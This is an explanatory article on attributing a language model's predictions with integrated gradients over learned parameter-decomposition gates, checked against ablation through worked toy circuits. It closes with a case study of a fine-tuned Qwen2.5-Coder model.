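# Integrated gradients on learned gates: tracing a prediction through a network's layers, and testing the trace by ablation

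## Gates, ablation and integrated gradients

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Much of the field deals with attribution, which means estimating how much each part contributed to a given output. Integrated gradients on learned gates is one attribution method. A training procedure gives each small part of the network a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the network needs that part. A calculation with derivatives then uses the gates to score each part's contribution to one predicted word. Ablation checks these estimates directly by removing a part and seeing whether the prediction changes. The scores take much less computation than ablations, but the two do not always agree.

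### A network with masks on its parts

Most language models are transformers, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector already there, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Because every layer adds to the same sum, a component in an early layer can affect the output directly or through any later layer.

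After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small model that has four layers, 768 numbers in the residual stream at each position and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP.

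A component is any part of such a network that we can score or remove: a neuron, an attention head, a matrix or a slice of a matrix. If a component produces the vector v, we can multiply v by a number m, called a mask, so that the rest of the network receives m × v. A mask of 1 leaves the component intact, 0 removes it, and 0.5 halves its output. When every component has its own mask at every token position, we write m for the whole list of masks, and the model's output becomes a function F(m). Here F will usually be the logit of one chosen token after one prompt. F(1) is the original model's output, with every mask at 1, and F(0) is the output with every masked component removed.

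### Removing components

Single ablation sets one mask to 0 and leaves all the others at 1. Its effect on the logit is

F(1) − F(1, except mᵢ = 0).

A positive effect means the component was raising the logit. Joint ablation sets several masks to 0 in the same run. Its effect can differ from the sum of the single effects, and this difference is called the interaction. In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Removing one component lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The two single drops add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, point to such interactions when they caution that ablations are not truly causal measurements.

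Setting a mask to 0 is the crudest way to remove a component. Some components produce nearly the same output on every text, and the later layers have adapted to that constant, so deleting it may ruin the prediction for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. Experimenters therefore often substitute the component's average output over many texts. In activation patching, the substitute comes from a second prompt. For example, one runs the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and measures how far the logit for "Paris" falls. In all these variants, the network receives m × v + (1 − m) × v′, where the baseline v′ is zero in plain ablation, an average in mean ablation, and the value from the other prompt in patching.

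Every ablation needs its own run of the model, and this expense is an old problem. In a paper from the late 1980s on trimming needless units from small networks, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring that for n units takes n passes through the training data. They attached a coefficient aᵢ to each unit instead, with 1 for a normal unit and 0 for one that has no influence, and estimated the effect of removal from the slope at the intact network:

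E(aᵢ = 0) − E(aᵢ = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂aᵢ, taken at aᵢ = 1.

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network, computes this slope for all units at once, with every coefficient kept at 1. This method assumes that the error changes linearly as a coefficient goes from 1 to 0.

Mozer and Smolensky tried the shortcut on a network that needed only one of its four inputs. Removing that input gave it a relevance of 5.36, while the slope gave 0.46. The slope was too small by a factor of more than ten, but both measures put the other three inputs close to zero, so the ranking was usable. In a second network, one hidden unit implemented a rule that handles 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the rule unit's slope was slightly lower than the exception unit's (0.029 against 0.033). Squared error flattens as the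 output approaches its target, so a unit that brings the output close to the target has almost no slope. A linear error measure corrected the ranking, giving 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. More generally, the slope at one point can be tiny even when the total change is large.

### How parameter decomposition learns gates

The coefficient in *Skeletonization* was a notational device that stayed at 1. In parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into pieces, the gate is learned during training and differs from token to token.

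The split works on each weight matrix W separately:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product UᵢVᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given an activation vector x, the subcomponent computes the inner product of Vᵢ with x and outputs Uᵢ multiplied by that number. A mask on the subcomponent scales this output. The remainder Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, since networks can store more computations in a matrix than it has dimensions.

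There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. The useful splits are those in which the network needs only a few pieces at a time. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by the company behind the 2026 work, uses the example that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt where this fact is irrelevant, removing the corresponding weights should do no harm. To find such a split, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains the subcomponents together with a second network that predicts the gates. A training step runs roughly as follows.

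1. The original model processes a text, and the procedure records its internal activations and its output.
2. The gate network takes in activations and predicts a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. In language models it does so at each token.
3. The procedure draws a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and sets the mask to mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ. The mask therefore lies somewhere between gᵢ and 1. A gate of 0.3 and a draw of 0.5 give a mask of 0.65.
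4. The model runs again with the masked weights. A loss term penalises any difference between this output and the original one.
5. Another loss term penalises every gate for being above 0.

The last two steps have opposing effects. Without the penalty on gates, the gate network could output 1 everywhere, so every mask would be 1 and the match would be perfect but uninformative. The penalty lowers gates except where lowering them would damage the output.

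A gate of 0 is a claim that the subcomponent can be fully or partly removed at that token without changing the model's output. The claim covers every combination of partial removals among the unneeded subcomponents. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both as needed, because deleting only one changes the output, even though deleting both does not. A gate of 1 means that the subcomponent cannot be even partly removed without changing the output, and its mask in training is always exactly 1. A gate between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the mask, so with a gate of 0.3, any mask from 0.3 upwards should leave the output unchanged.

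The gate also differs from the size of the subcomponent's output. A subcomponent can respond strongly to its input activations and still have a gate of 0 if later layers suppress its output.

The gate network has grown since the first version. In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent its own very small network, which took in only the inner product of Vᵢ with x. That is too little information for text. In Christensen and Smith's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", these networks would have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same gate, although the second probably matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith therefore added an attention step so that the gate could depend on the surrounding tokens. For the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a single eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations in front of all 24 weight matrices and outputs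 38,912 gates for each token. By the dimensions they list, it has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model whose subcomponents it gates. Each gate is therefore a large auxiliary model's prediction, and it may be wrong.

How hard the training tests the gates depends on the choice of rᵢ. The 2025 method is stochastic, meaning it draws each rᵢ at random, so it tests the average case. When many subcomponents are unneeded, the small errors from masking them mostly cancel, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained this way had permitted masks that made the output worse than random. They therefore added adversarial masking, in which an optimiser adjusts the rᵢ to make the masked model's output as different from the original as it can. The subcomponents and gates have to train against these masks as well.

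The adversary is deliberately limited, however. Each unneeded subcomponent still contributes a little noise, and an unrestricted optimiser could keep all the noise of one sign and remove the rest, spoiling a decomposition that works well in practice. Training therefore carries one set of rᵢ values over from batch to batch and takes only three optimisation steps on each batch, so the values have little chance to adapt to particular texts.

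In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also chose to learn gates by ablation because gradient attributions are often poor approximations to a component's causal importance. For the same reason, they dropped an earlier decomposition method's use of gradients to pick out the important components. Integrated gradients on gates use gradients again, but only after the decomposition is complete, to provide information that the gates lack. A gate has no sign, so it does not distinguish a subcomponent that raises a given token's logit from one that lowers it. It is also not specific to any one prediction, since the training loss compares the outputs at every position in the text and over the whole vocabulary.

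### From gates to scores

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to divide a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. In the paper's example, f(x) equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a score based only on the slope would be zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This is the same flat-slope problem as in *Skeletonization*. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from the baseline, x = 0, to the actual value. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

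Kai's *A Developer Inside a Code Model* (2026), a post by the team behind a tool for keeping codebases consistent, applies the method to gates across eight layers of a language model. The post names the method without writing it out. With gates in the place of inputs, the definition of Sundararajan and colleagues gives the following procedure. Choose the target token and let F be its logit. Compute the gates for the prompt once and hold them fixed. Set every mask to α times its gate and let α rise from 0 to 1, so that all the components fade in together, each in proportion to its own gate. Along the way, record how strongly F responds to a small change in each mask. Average these responses for each component and multiply by its gate:

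Aᵢ = gᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂mᵢ (αg) dα.

Here g is the list of all gates, and the derivative is evaluated where the masks equal αg. A positive Aᵢ means the component raised the target logit along this path, and a negative Aᵢ means the component lowered it. Kai's *Attribution graph* is an interactive diagram of such scores. Each circle is one subcomponent at one token, colored lime if it raised the logit and copper if it lowered it.

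A computer replaces the integral with a sum over K evenly spaced points:

Aᵢ ≈ gᵢ × (1/K) × Σₖ ∂F/∂mᵢ ((k/K)g), for k = 1, …, K.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though for a strongly nonlinear translation network they used between 100 and 1,000.

Whether K is large enough can be read off from a property called completeness. For the exact integral, the scores add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path:

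Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(g) − F(0).

So one adds up the computed scores, compares the total with F(g) − F(0), and uses more points if the two do not match. The check needs only one extra run, at m = 0, because the sum already includes the run at m = g. In the small example above, the true change is 1, and the score is 0.8 with ten points and 0.98 with a hundred.

A passed check means that the numerical integration is accurate, not that each component has received the right share. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their values are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, a rule from economics for sharing costs, assigns half to each input. Both sets of scores add up to the whole change, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one or the other "somewhat subjective".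 They argue for the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives the same score to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

The formula multiplies by the gate, so a component with a gate of 0 receives a score of 0 whatever its derivative. If the gate network has wrongly closed a gate, the error will not show up in the scores. The scores sum to F(g) − F(0). If the decomposition covers every attention and MLP matrix, then at F(0) only the current token's vector is left (biases aside), and it passes straight to the output matrix. The scores therefore do not account for any difference between F(g) and the original model, F(1).

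### Why one calculation covers every layer

The masks in all layers are arguments of the same function F, whose value is a single number, so one backward pass computes the derivative of F with respect to every mask. The derivative for an early component includes its influence through all the later ones, so there is no need to score the layers one after another and then combine the results. The only requirement for scoring a layer is that it has gates; a layer without them still takes part in the computation.

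Integrated gradients require far fewer runs than ablation. In the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, an average of 205 subcomponents per token have a gate above 0. Ablating each one separately on a ten-token prompt takes about 2,000 runs, and ablating every pair as well takes around two million. Integrated gradients with 100 points need 100 forward and backward passes, and would need no more for ten times as many subcomponents, provided that the sum still passes the completeness check.

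### The path leaves the range that training covers

The gates are learned with masks drawn between g and 1, but the attribution path covers a different range, from 0 to g.

| Gate | Masks that occur in training | Masks on the attribution path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 throughout |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 only | 0 to 1 |

For any component with a gate above 0, the mask values used in training and those on the path overlap only at the gate itself. The mismatch is greatest for the components that matter most. With a gate of 1, training always keeps the mask at 1, while the path moves it through every value from 0 upwards, and does so for all such components together. The derivatives along the path are real, but they describe a network with most of its needed weights turned down, and nothing in the training makes that network behave like the original. This is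 an inference from the two definitions, not an experimental result, and how much it affects a given model's scores would have to be measured.

At the end of the path, every mask equals its gate. Bushnaq and colleagues do not train on that setting directly, because a decomposition can learn to match the output there without capturing more of the model's real computation. Their original model has a prediction loss of 2.71 (lower is better). The loss is 2.84 with random masks from the permitted range and the remainder Δ left out, and 2.99 with the gates themselves as masks. The match is therefore already looser at the edge of the permitted range than it is on average inside it, and the rest of the path lies outside that range. Christensen and Smith do include the setting m = g in their training loss, so their decompositions should fit better at that point, but their training does not cover the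 rest of the path either.

Ablating a component with a gate of 1 also takes its mask out of the trained range, since the mask goes from 1 to 0. But a single ablation leaves every other mask at 1, so it measures how the original model's output changes when that one component is removed. The attribution path, by contrast, starts from a network with all its gated components missing and ends at a network that still differs from the original.

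## Small circuits worked by hand

In a circuit with one or two components, the logit is a short formula and every score has an exact value. The four circuits below have all their gates at 1, so the attribution path ends at the intact network and F(g) equals F(1). Any disagreement between the scores then comes from the methods themselves and not from a badly learned gate. For each component i, we compute three quantities:

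- the gradient, ∂F/∂mᵢ with every mask at 1;
- the integrated gradient, Aᵢ, which averages ∂F/∂mᵢ while all the masks rise together from 0 to 1;
- the single ablation, Dᵢ, which is the drop in F when mᵢ goes from 1 to 0 and the other masks stay at 1.

### Four circuits

Suppose that two components in different layers form a chain, so that neither has any effect without the other. The logit is a product, F = 6·m₁·m₂, and its derivative with respect to m₁ is 6m₂. With both masks at 1, the gradient is 6. On the path m₂ equals α, so the derivative is 6α and

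A₁ = ∫₀¹ 6α dα = 3.

Setting m₁ to 0 lowers the logit from 6 to 0, so D₁ = 6. The formula is symmetric in the two components, so the second has the same three values. Removing both also lowers the logit by 6. The integrated gradients add up to this joint effect, as completeness requires, but each is only half the drop from removing one component.

In a backup circuit, either component is enough by itself: F = 6(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂). The logit is 6 if at least one mask is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The derivative with respect to m₁ is 6(1 − m₂), which is 0 at the intact network. On the path it is 6(1 − α), so

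A₁ = ∫₀¹ 6(1 − α) dα = 3.

Removing one component leaves the logit at 6, so D₁ = 0, but removing both lowers the logit by 6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how to find such backups in transformers by ranking components on how much their ablation effect grows once the main components are removed. Here that effect grows from 0 to 6.

The chain and the backup circuit have the same integrated gradients and the same joint ablation effect. But removing one component eliminates the logit in the chain and changes nothing in the backup circuit. Nobody could tell from the scores which circuit produced them.

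The saturation circuit, F = 6·min(1, 2m), has one component and shows the flat-slope problem again. The slope is 12 until m reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the gradient at m = 1 is 0. The integrated gradient is 12 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 6, and ablating the component lowers F by the same amount, from 6 to 0.

The last circuit contains a component with a hidden role: F = −3m₁ + 6m₁m₂. On its own, component 1 lowers the logit by 3, but component 2 depends on it to add 6. The two derivatives are −3 + 6m₂ and 6m₁, which gives gradients of 3 and 6. Along the path,

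A₁ = ∫₀¹ (−3 + 6α) dα = −3 + 3 = 0, and A₂ = ∫₀¹ 6α dα = 3.

The intact logit is 3. It falls to 0 without component 1 and to −3 without component 2, so D₁ = 3 and D₂ = 6. The logit's derivative with respect to component 1 is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the two halves cancel, giving component 1 a score of 0. An attribution graph that omits low scores would therefore omit component 1, even though removing it reduces the logit to 0.

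| Circuit | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Single ablation | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 6m₁m₂ | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 6 |
| Backup, 6(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂) | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 6 |
| Saturation, 6·min(1, 2m) | 0 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Hidden role, −3m₁ + 6m₁m₂ | 3, 6 | 0, 3 | 3, 6 | 3 |

The plain gradient matches the single ablation everywhere except in the saturation circuit, and that is the only circuit where integrated gradients match it.

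### Terms that several gates share

The chain, backup and hidden-role formulas are linear in each gate, meaning that F changes along a straight line when one mask moves and the others stay fixed. Any such function is a sum of products of masks. Take one term with k gates, c·m₁m₂…mₖ. Its derivative with respect to m₁ is c·m₂…mₖ, which equals c at the intact network. On the path, each of the k − 1 remaining masks equals α, so

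A₁ = ∫₀¹ cαᵏ⁻¹ dα = c/k.

Ablating component 1 deletes the whole term, so D₁ = c. Integrated gradients split a shared term equally among its k gates, whereas each single ablation counts it in full. A component's score in a longer formula is the sum of these amounts over all the terms that contain its gate. For component 1 of the hidden-role circuit, this gives −3 + 6/2 = 0 by integrated gradients and −3 + 6 = 3 by ablation.

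The split matters more as chains get longer. If ten components in a row are all needed to add 6 units to a logit, each scores 0.6. A separate component that adds 1 unit scores 1 and ranks above all ten, although removing it lowers the logit by only 1 and removing any of the ten lowers it by 6. Gates below 1 shrink the scores further, to (c/k) × g₁g₂…gₖ by the same steps, while ablation in the original model still gives c.

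### Curvature and interaction

Real networks are not linear in each gate, because activation functions and normalisation bend the response to a single mask. To cover the general case, we can write the single ablation as an integral too. Keep every other mask at 1 and fade in component i alone. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂mᵢ (1, …, α, …, 1) dα = F(1) − F(1, except mᵢ = 0) = Dᵢ.

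Integrating along a path that moves only one gate therefore gives exactly the effect of ablating that gate alone. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise note that when only one input variable changes, completeness requires its score to equal the whole change in output. In the chain, the derivative 6m₂ stays at 6 along this path, so the integral is 6. The derivative stays at 6(1 − m₂) = 0 in the backup circuit and at −3 + 6 = 3 for component 1 in the hidden-role circuit. All three values match the ablations in the table.

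The gradient uses only the last point of this one-gate path, so it is wrong if the derivative changes with mᵢ itself (curvature in one gate). Integrated gradients correct this error by following mᵢ all the way from 0 to 1, but they also move the other masks, so they are wrong if the derivative depends on those masks (interaction between gates). In a circuit that is linear in each gate, this interaction gives integrated gradients an error that the plain gradient does not have.

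With two gates, the remaining error has an exact size:

D₁ − A₁ = ∫₀¹ ∫_α¹ ∂²F/∂m₁∂m₂ (α, s) ds dα.

The mixed second derivative measures how much the slope in one mask changes as the other mask changes, and the integral covers half of the unit square. In the chain, this derivative is 6 everywhere, so the error is 6 × ½ = 3, the difference between 6 and 3 in the table. In the backup circuit, it is −6, and the error is 0 − 3 = −3. If the derivative is zero everywhere, F is a sum of separate functions of each mask, and integrated gradients equal the single ablations even if those functions are nonlinear.

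Both errors occur in F = 6m₁²m₂. The gradients are 12 and 6, the integrated gradients are 4 and 2, and the single ablations are 6 and 6.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves related results for activation patching. The interaction between a component and the signals that bypass it depends on how far changing the prompt moves each of them and on the curvature between them. It shrinks when the substitute activations are close to the originals. The joint effect of patching several components at once equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more components.

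These terms can be large. Researchers had identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses to pick the right name in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that has no repeated name. Patching the 26 heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, and patching the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by 3.68, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The 118 heads increase the right name's lead when the 26 are intact but reduce it when the 26 are patched.

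### Averages over the order of joining

Splitting shared terms equally is a standard idea in cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of adding the players one at a time. Here the components are the players and the logit is the payoff.

In the chain, component 1 adds 0 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. In the backup circuit, it adds 6 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, which again averages to 3. In the hidden-role circuit, the two contributions are −3 and 3, which average to 0. These Shapley values all equal the integrated gradients. Ablating a single component gives its contribution when it joins last.

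This match follows from a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, stated in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The theorem applies to functions that are linear in each gate. When every mask equals t, the derivative for one component is its expected contribution if each of the others is independently present with probability t. Averaging this derivative over t from 0 to 1 gives the component's Shapley value. A mask of 0.3 on every component can therefore stand for a 30 per cent chance that each one is switched on.

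Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show that Shapley values and integrated gradients agree for every pair of start and end points exactly when F is the sum of a function that is linear in each variable and functions of single variables. The formula 6m₁²m₂ is outside this class. Its Shapley values are 3 for m₁ and 3 for m₂, because the square has no effect when each component is fully on or fully off, while its integrated gradients are 4 and 2.

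In general, integrated gradients correspond to the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players that can be divided without limit. If we cut each component into many thin slices, treat every slice as a player and add the slices in random order, then nearly the same fraction of each component is present at any stage of a typical order. Such an order closely follows the path where all masks rise together. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) gives the formal version, in which the Shapley values of finer and finer subdivisions converge to the Aumann–Shapley value.

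How much the order matters in practice depends on the experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effect of removing each attention head from an otherwise intact run, which corresponds to joining last, with the effect of restoring it in a run on a different prompt, which corresponds to joining first. In GPT-2 small, when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. In the larger GPT-2 medium, on the name task with no repeated name in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.15. An average over orders is a fair summary in the first case, but in the second it combines two rankings that have little in common.

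### What the axioms justify

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms rather than experiments. Besides completeness, they require that a variable with no influence on the function gets a score of 0, that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of the scores for each function, and that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Only methods that integrate gradients along a path, or average over several such paths, meet all four requirements, according to a theorem from the literature on cost sharing. The straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) questions the uniqueness claim, because the original proofs cover a different class of functions from neural networks.

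Even a flawless uniqueness proof would show only that integrated gradients are the right method for someone who wants those axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They also distinguish attribution from causal effects, which concern what would happen under an intervention. None of the axioms covers what happens when someone removes one component and leaves the rest.

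In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on what a user can infer about interventions from the scores alone. The user has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one input feature changes slightly. If the scores come from a complete and linear method and the class of possible models is rich enough, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing, because two models can have the same scores and respond in opposite ways.

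This is a worst-case result about small changes to inputs, so it does not show that the scores for a typical network are useless, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets. The chain and the backup circuit already illustrate the same point for ablation with two gates. The practical danger is reading a score near zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that did this for eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero, and the hidden-role circuit is a counterexample to that inference. They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant change, which for a component means ablating it.

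### Should the scores add up?

An accounting example from Sun and Sundararajan shows why completeness is useful. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by the slope of spending at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30. Sun and Sundararajan reject this division because it adds up to 130.5, more than the total increase. Their formula gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

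Each rejected number is still a correct measure of how much less the firm would have spent without that one change. If the amount had stayed at 4 and the other two changes had still happened, spending would have been 72, which is 18 less than it was. Shares have to add up when someone is dividing responsibility for the 86 among departments, but not when someone is asking what the firm would have saved by avoiding one change.

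The same disagreement came up on LessWrong, a discussion forum, under Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends using integrated gradients to measure how strongly parts of a network interact. One commenter doubted that anyone needs completeness and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. He also saw no sensible way to get completeness, or to divide up credit in general. The reply was that completeness keeps the scores properly normalised and that numbers without any such bound hardly count as attributions, though neither side claimed much confidence.

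The circuits support the sceptic's view of causal claims. In the chain, the single-ablation effects add up to 12 but the joint effect is 6, so no scores can both equal the single-ablation effects and add up to the total. Completeness does have one advantage in the backup circuit, where single ablation gives both components a 0 but complete scores must add up to 6. The post gives up completeness when it combines scores from many texts, because it takes their root mean square to keep positive and negative values from cancelling.

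Integrated gradients are slower than ablation for a single component, since one ablation takes only one extra run. But a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so integrated gradients with 100 points take about as much compute as 300 ablations, and they take less once there are more than about 300 components to score. The saving is larger for connections. If two layers have 1,000 components each, ablating every connection separately and measuring the effect on the model's loss takes a million runs, while integrated gradients with 50 points take 50,000 forward and backward passes.

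This suggests using the scores to select candidates and ablation to test them. But a component with a hidden role has a score near 0, so it would never be selected for ablation. How often this happens has to be measured. One practitioner wrote in another forum discussion that gradient-based scores, especially integrated gradients, are almost identical to ablation results, but gave no measurements.

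### Logits and logit differences

The four circuits measure one token's logit, but the predicted token depends on how that logit compares with the others. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a component can raise the target's logit a great deal without affecting the prediction. Suppose the target's logit is 12, its closest rival's is 9, and three components each add to the logits independently.

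| Component's contribution | Effect on target logit | Effect on logit difference | Logits after removal (target, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 to both tokens | 3 | 0 | 9, 6 |
| +1 to the target | 1 | 1 | 11, 9 |
| −4 to the rival | 0 | 4 | 12, 13 |

Of the three components, only the one that lowers the rival token's logit changes the predicted token when removed, but it appears irrelevant when we attribute the target's logit alone. Attributing the logit difference, F = z(target) − z(rival), ranks the three correctly. This takes no extra work, because we can compute the gradients of the difference directly.

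Removing a component makes the rival overtake the target only if it lowers the logit difference by more than its current value, which is 3 in the example. Khemais (2026) proves this criterion in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised network whose components add independently to a two-way decision. With a whole vocabulary, one also has to check that no third token overtakes both.

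Khemais also constructs a case where the choice of baseline determines whether the decision flips. On one prompt the difference is −1, and several components each contribute −0.5 to it. Each would contribute +1 on a matched prompt with the opposite decision. Patching in one component from the matched prompt raises the difference by 1.5, to +0.5, and flips the decision. Setting the same component to zero raises the difference by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the decision does not change. This circuit has neither curvature nor interaction, so the gradient, integrated gradients and ablation all agree for either baseline. The two experiments give different results only because they replace the component with different values.

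Measuring probabilities instead of logits can create apparent interactions between components. In the closing-bracket example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the drops in probability from removing each component alone added up to more than the original probability. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), compare the token's logit with those of all other tokens combined. Removing each component alone lowers the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32, and removing both lowers them by 3.22, which is within about 1 per cent of the sum. The two components therefore act almost independently on the log-odds, and nearly all of the apparent interaction comes from converting logits to probabilities.

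## Integrated gradients on the gates of a fine-tuned code model

The clearest published example of integrated gradients on learned gates is a case study that the Kai team posted on 12 May 2026, one week after Bushnaq and colleagues published the decomposition method it uses. It is a company's report on its own experiment and has not been peer reviewed. Its conclusion also suits the company's product, a tool for keeping codebases consistent. The team fine-tuned a code model on one developer's work and concluded that the training had taught the model nothing new. They think it changed "routing", meaning which existing circuits the model uses, how strongly, and on which tokens. They say they have not tested the circuits by ablation.

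### One developer's code

The base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, is a 28-layer transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained mainly on code. The Kai team fine-tuned it on 6,374 files (17 million tokens) from one developer's 20 repositories: 13 in Python, three in Rust, three in TypeScript and one in Go.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to a weight matrix:

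W′ = W + BA.

In a rank-32 LoRA, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. If W is 1,500 by 1,500, it has 2.25 million entries, while B and A together have 96,000. After training, adding BA to W gives an ordinary model of the original size. Kai compares this merged model with the base model. During fine-tuning, the prediction loss on the developer's files fell from 1.05 to 0.62.

The team's main example is the prompt "pub use crate::". In Rust, a line that begins this way makes something from elsewhere in the same package available under a shorter name, so the next token is usually the name of a module. The base model's top token is "error", with a probability of only 0.039, so it spreads its prediction over many names. The fine-tuned model's top token is "config", at 0.260, which according to Kai is what follows this phrase in the developer's own Rust packages. Kai does not give the base model's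 probability for "config", but it cannot be above 0.039, the probability of that model's top token, so fine-tuning made "config" at least 6.7 times as likely.

### Labels that described the text

The team first looked for the developer's influence with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They compared how often each feature fired at layer 12 in the two models. The rate changed noticeably for 1,848 features, and the 99th percentile of the change was 11.46 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, this is a factor of about 95,000, so in one of the two models such a feature fires on fewer than one token in 95,000. The team had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, label the features. It labelled the three that changed most as fields in the Django web framework, imports of Python's optparse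 module, and version numbers in package metadata. It looked as if fine-tuning had added a small set of the developer's favourite concepts.

The team rejected this reading because a firing rate measures how often a feature is active, not whether it affects the output. They also pointed out that text with a lot of Rust or Django would make the matching features look newly important even if fine-tuning had not changed them. This second objection applies only if the two rates come from different texts, because on the same text the mix of languages affects both models alike.

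Next they decomposed the fine-tuned model's weights, using adversarial masking as in the original method. Without the adversary, 99 per cent of the gates ended up above 0.5 and no longer separated needed components from unneeded ones. With it, each layer had a small set of active components, and DeepSeek-V3's labels for them seemed to describe the developer's code. For example, "pub" and "use" were labelled as Rust visibility declarations, and three slashes as Rust documentation comments. The team nearly published this as their result.

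They changed their minds after a control experiment in which they decomposed the base model on the same code, used the same labelling prompt, and got the same Rust labels. The labels therefore described the text used to train the decompositions and were no evidence about the fine-tuning.

The components themselves may still have differed. DeepSeek-V3 wrote each label from the tokens on which the component fires most. In a subcomponent UVᵀ, the vector V determines when the subcomponent responds, and U determines what it adds to the rest of the network. If fine-tuning changed U and left V alone, a component that responds to "crate::" could start to promote "config" and still get the same label.

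Readers can look through the labelled components in an online browser from Kai. These components come from layer 13, which the attribution graph does not cover, so their labels do not help interpret the graph's circles.

### More active components at layer 12

The labels did not distinguish the models, so the team compared the sets of active components at layer 12 on the same text. In an attention block, the key projection helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value projection determines what information it takes from them.

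| Layer 12 | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| All active components | 14 | 42 |
| Value projection | 9 | 23 |
| Key projection | 2 | 9 |
| Other matrices (by subtraction) | 3 | 10 |
| Adversarial KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.27 |

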